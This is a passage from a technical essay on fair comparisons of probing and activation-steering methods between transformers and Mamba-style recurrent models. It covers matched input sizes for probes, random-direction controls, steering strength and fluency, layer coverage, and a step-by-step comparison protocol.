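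A second safeguard is to give the probe the same number of inputs at both sites. An experimenter can compress the state to 2,560 numbers, for example with a fixed random projection, and train the same type of probe on each site. A good result from the compressed state can't come from extra inputs, but the compression may lose information, so a poor result is weak evidence against the state.

Edits that remove several directions at once need a similar control. On the bracket task, Jiang deleted directions from the 128-dimensional stream of a small transformer. Deleting 100 directions chosen by probes removed 93 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy, but deleting 100 random ones removed 59 per cent. With 32 directions, the losses were 83 and 4 per cent, which is much clearer evidence that the chosen directions matter. A comparison that deleted 32 directions from one model and 100 from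 another would mostly have measured the difference in how many directions were deleted.

### Edits of unequal strength

The sizes of steering vectors can't be compared directly across models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) searched for a good multiplier on one task from 5 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and from 200 to 800 in Qwen-2-7B, although both models are transformers of similar size. Wang and Reid say that the lengths of residual vectors and states aren't comparable measures of steering strength.

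Their results on Mamba-2 show how much the strength of an edit can matter at a single site. When they capped guarded edits to the state at a small fixed fraction of the activation's size, successes in the naming test fell from 258 to 49 of 335. The target word's rank still improved on 332 trials, so the weaker edits nearly always helped, but seldom enough to count as a success. A study that used weak edits on the state and strong ones on the stream would seriously underrate the state.

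The dose of a steering edit also depends on how long the edit lasts and how many layers it changes. An edit to the recurrent state carries forward and fades at a rate set by the decay, while an edit to the residual stream has to be repeated. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a form of KV-cache steering that controls its strength mainly by changing how many layers it edits.

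Since the inputs can't be equalised, experimenters should compare sites at the same loss of fluency. To do this, they can try a range of strengths at each site and plot the effect against that loss. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) plots its results in this way and sets apart the points where a combined score for fluency and format falls to 4.0 or below. This matters because strong edits can ruin the text. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering with features lowered Llama-8B's average coherence from 4.57 to 2.24, while a simple prompt left it at 4.62. A state edit that adds 25 points of the target behaviour but ruins the text is not better than a stream edit that adds 20 points and leaves the text readable.

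Fluency is hard to measure. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found no clear relation between perplexity and the coherence of steered text. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed even when the text had become incoherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. This works for comparing two sites in one model, but between architectures it would mix damage from the edit with differences between the unsteered models. It is better to have one outside judge, human or model, rate all the text without being told which edit produced it.

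### Layers left out of the count

Studies of recurrent states often cover only some layers because each state is so large. Wang and Reid's word-list experiment shows how this can make models appear to differ when they don't. The counts below are averages over the last quarter of each 80-word list and include a word if it is among the lens's top five predictions in at least one layer.

| Model | Partial coverage | Full coverage |
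|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 0.3 (sparse selection) | 7.5 (63 layers) |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 3.1 (23 layers) | 6.7 (63 layers) |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | – | 5.9 (23 layers) |

Full coverage means every layer except the last, which is the lens's target. Using 23 layers fully covers Mamba-3, which has 24, but leaves out nearly two thirds of Mamba-2. With full coverage of every model, the counts fall slightly across the generations of Mamba. Without it, the counts of 0.3, 3.1 and 5.9 wrongly suggest that each generation holds more of the list than the one before. A second counting method, which breaks each state's reading down into a small set of words, gives 18.7 for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2.

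Full coverage still favours models with more layers. The top-five lists have up to 315 places for a model with 63 layers and 115 for one with 23. Some of those places will go to common names and cities whether or not they were in the model's input. Counting how often words from a second list of the same kind, left out of the input, appear in the top fives would show how many matches to expect by chance.

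The comparison with transformers has the same gap as the steering experiments. Wang and Reid recovered 2.1 words from Pythia's residual stream, well below the counts for the Mamba states, and they quote 0.7 for Qwen3.6-27B. But nobody applied the lens to the transformers' KV caches, so these counts don't show that Mamba retains more of the list than a transformer does.

### A protocol

A fair test of a technique on two architectures could go as follows.

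1. Choose a transformer and a recurrent model of similar size, trained on the same text, and use only questions that both answer correctly without an edit.
2. Test three conditions in each model: the residual stream, the memory, and both together. In a hybrid, the memory includes the recurrent states and the KV cache, tested separately and together.
3. Check the tensors. The probe and the edit must act on the same one, and a large edit must visibly change the output.
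4. Divide the questions into two sets. Use the first to choose the layers, the strength and the form of the edit, with the same number of attempts for every condition. Include at least two forms, because a different edit can reverse the ranking of the models.
5. Cover all layers, or the same fraction of them in each model.
6. Add the controls: random directions of equal size for steering, and shuffled labels and equal dimensions for probes.
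7. Report the results on the second set of questions, at equal damage to fluency.

The next table gives the conclusion that each pattern of steering results would support, assuming that the differences are larger than chance.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Stream edits work equally well in both models | The technique transfers unchanged, whatever the memory edits do |
| The transformer leads on the stream and the recurrent model leads on memory | Neither model is easier to steer in general, and each needs its own site |
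| Memory edits beat stream edits in the recurrent model only | The recurrent state offers extra leverage |
| Memory edits beat stream edits by a similar margin in both | Memory is a good place to steer, and recurrence adds nothing special |
| The recurrent model trails in all three conditions | The technique works less well on this recurrent model |
| Edits fail everywhere in both models | The steering vector or the task is at fault, and the test says nothing about architecture |
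| A gap disappears at equal damage to fluency | One model had received a stronger edit |

Editing both sites together helps to interpret the third row. If the combined edit does no better than the memory edit alone, the state may be a more effective place to make the same change. If it does better, the two sites probably contribute different things.

Even a clear pattern from one pair of models could be due to something other than architecture, such as the random starting point of training. Jiang's results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. Removing the directions that encode parity from a small Mamba reduced its above-chance accuracy by an average of 46 per cent, with a standard deviation of 40 points over four runs. A second transformer trained from another seed, like the second Pythia in the comparison of sparse autoencoder features, would show how much two models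 of the same architecture differ. A gap between the transformer and the recurrent model counts as evidence about architecture only if it is clearly larger than the gap between the two transformers.
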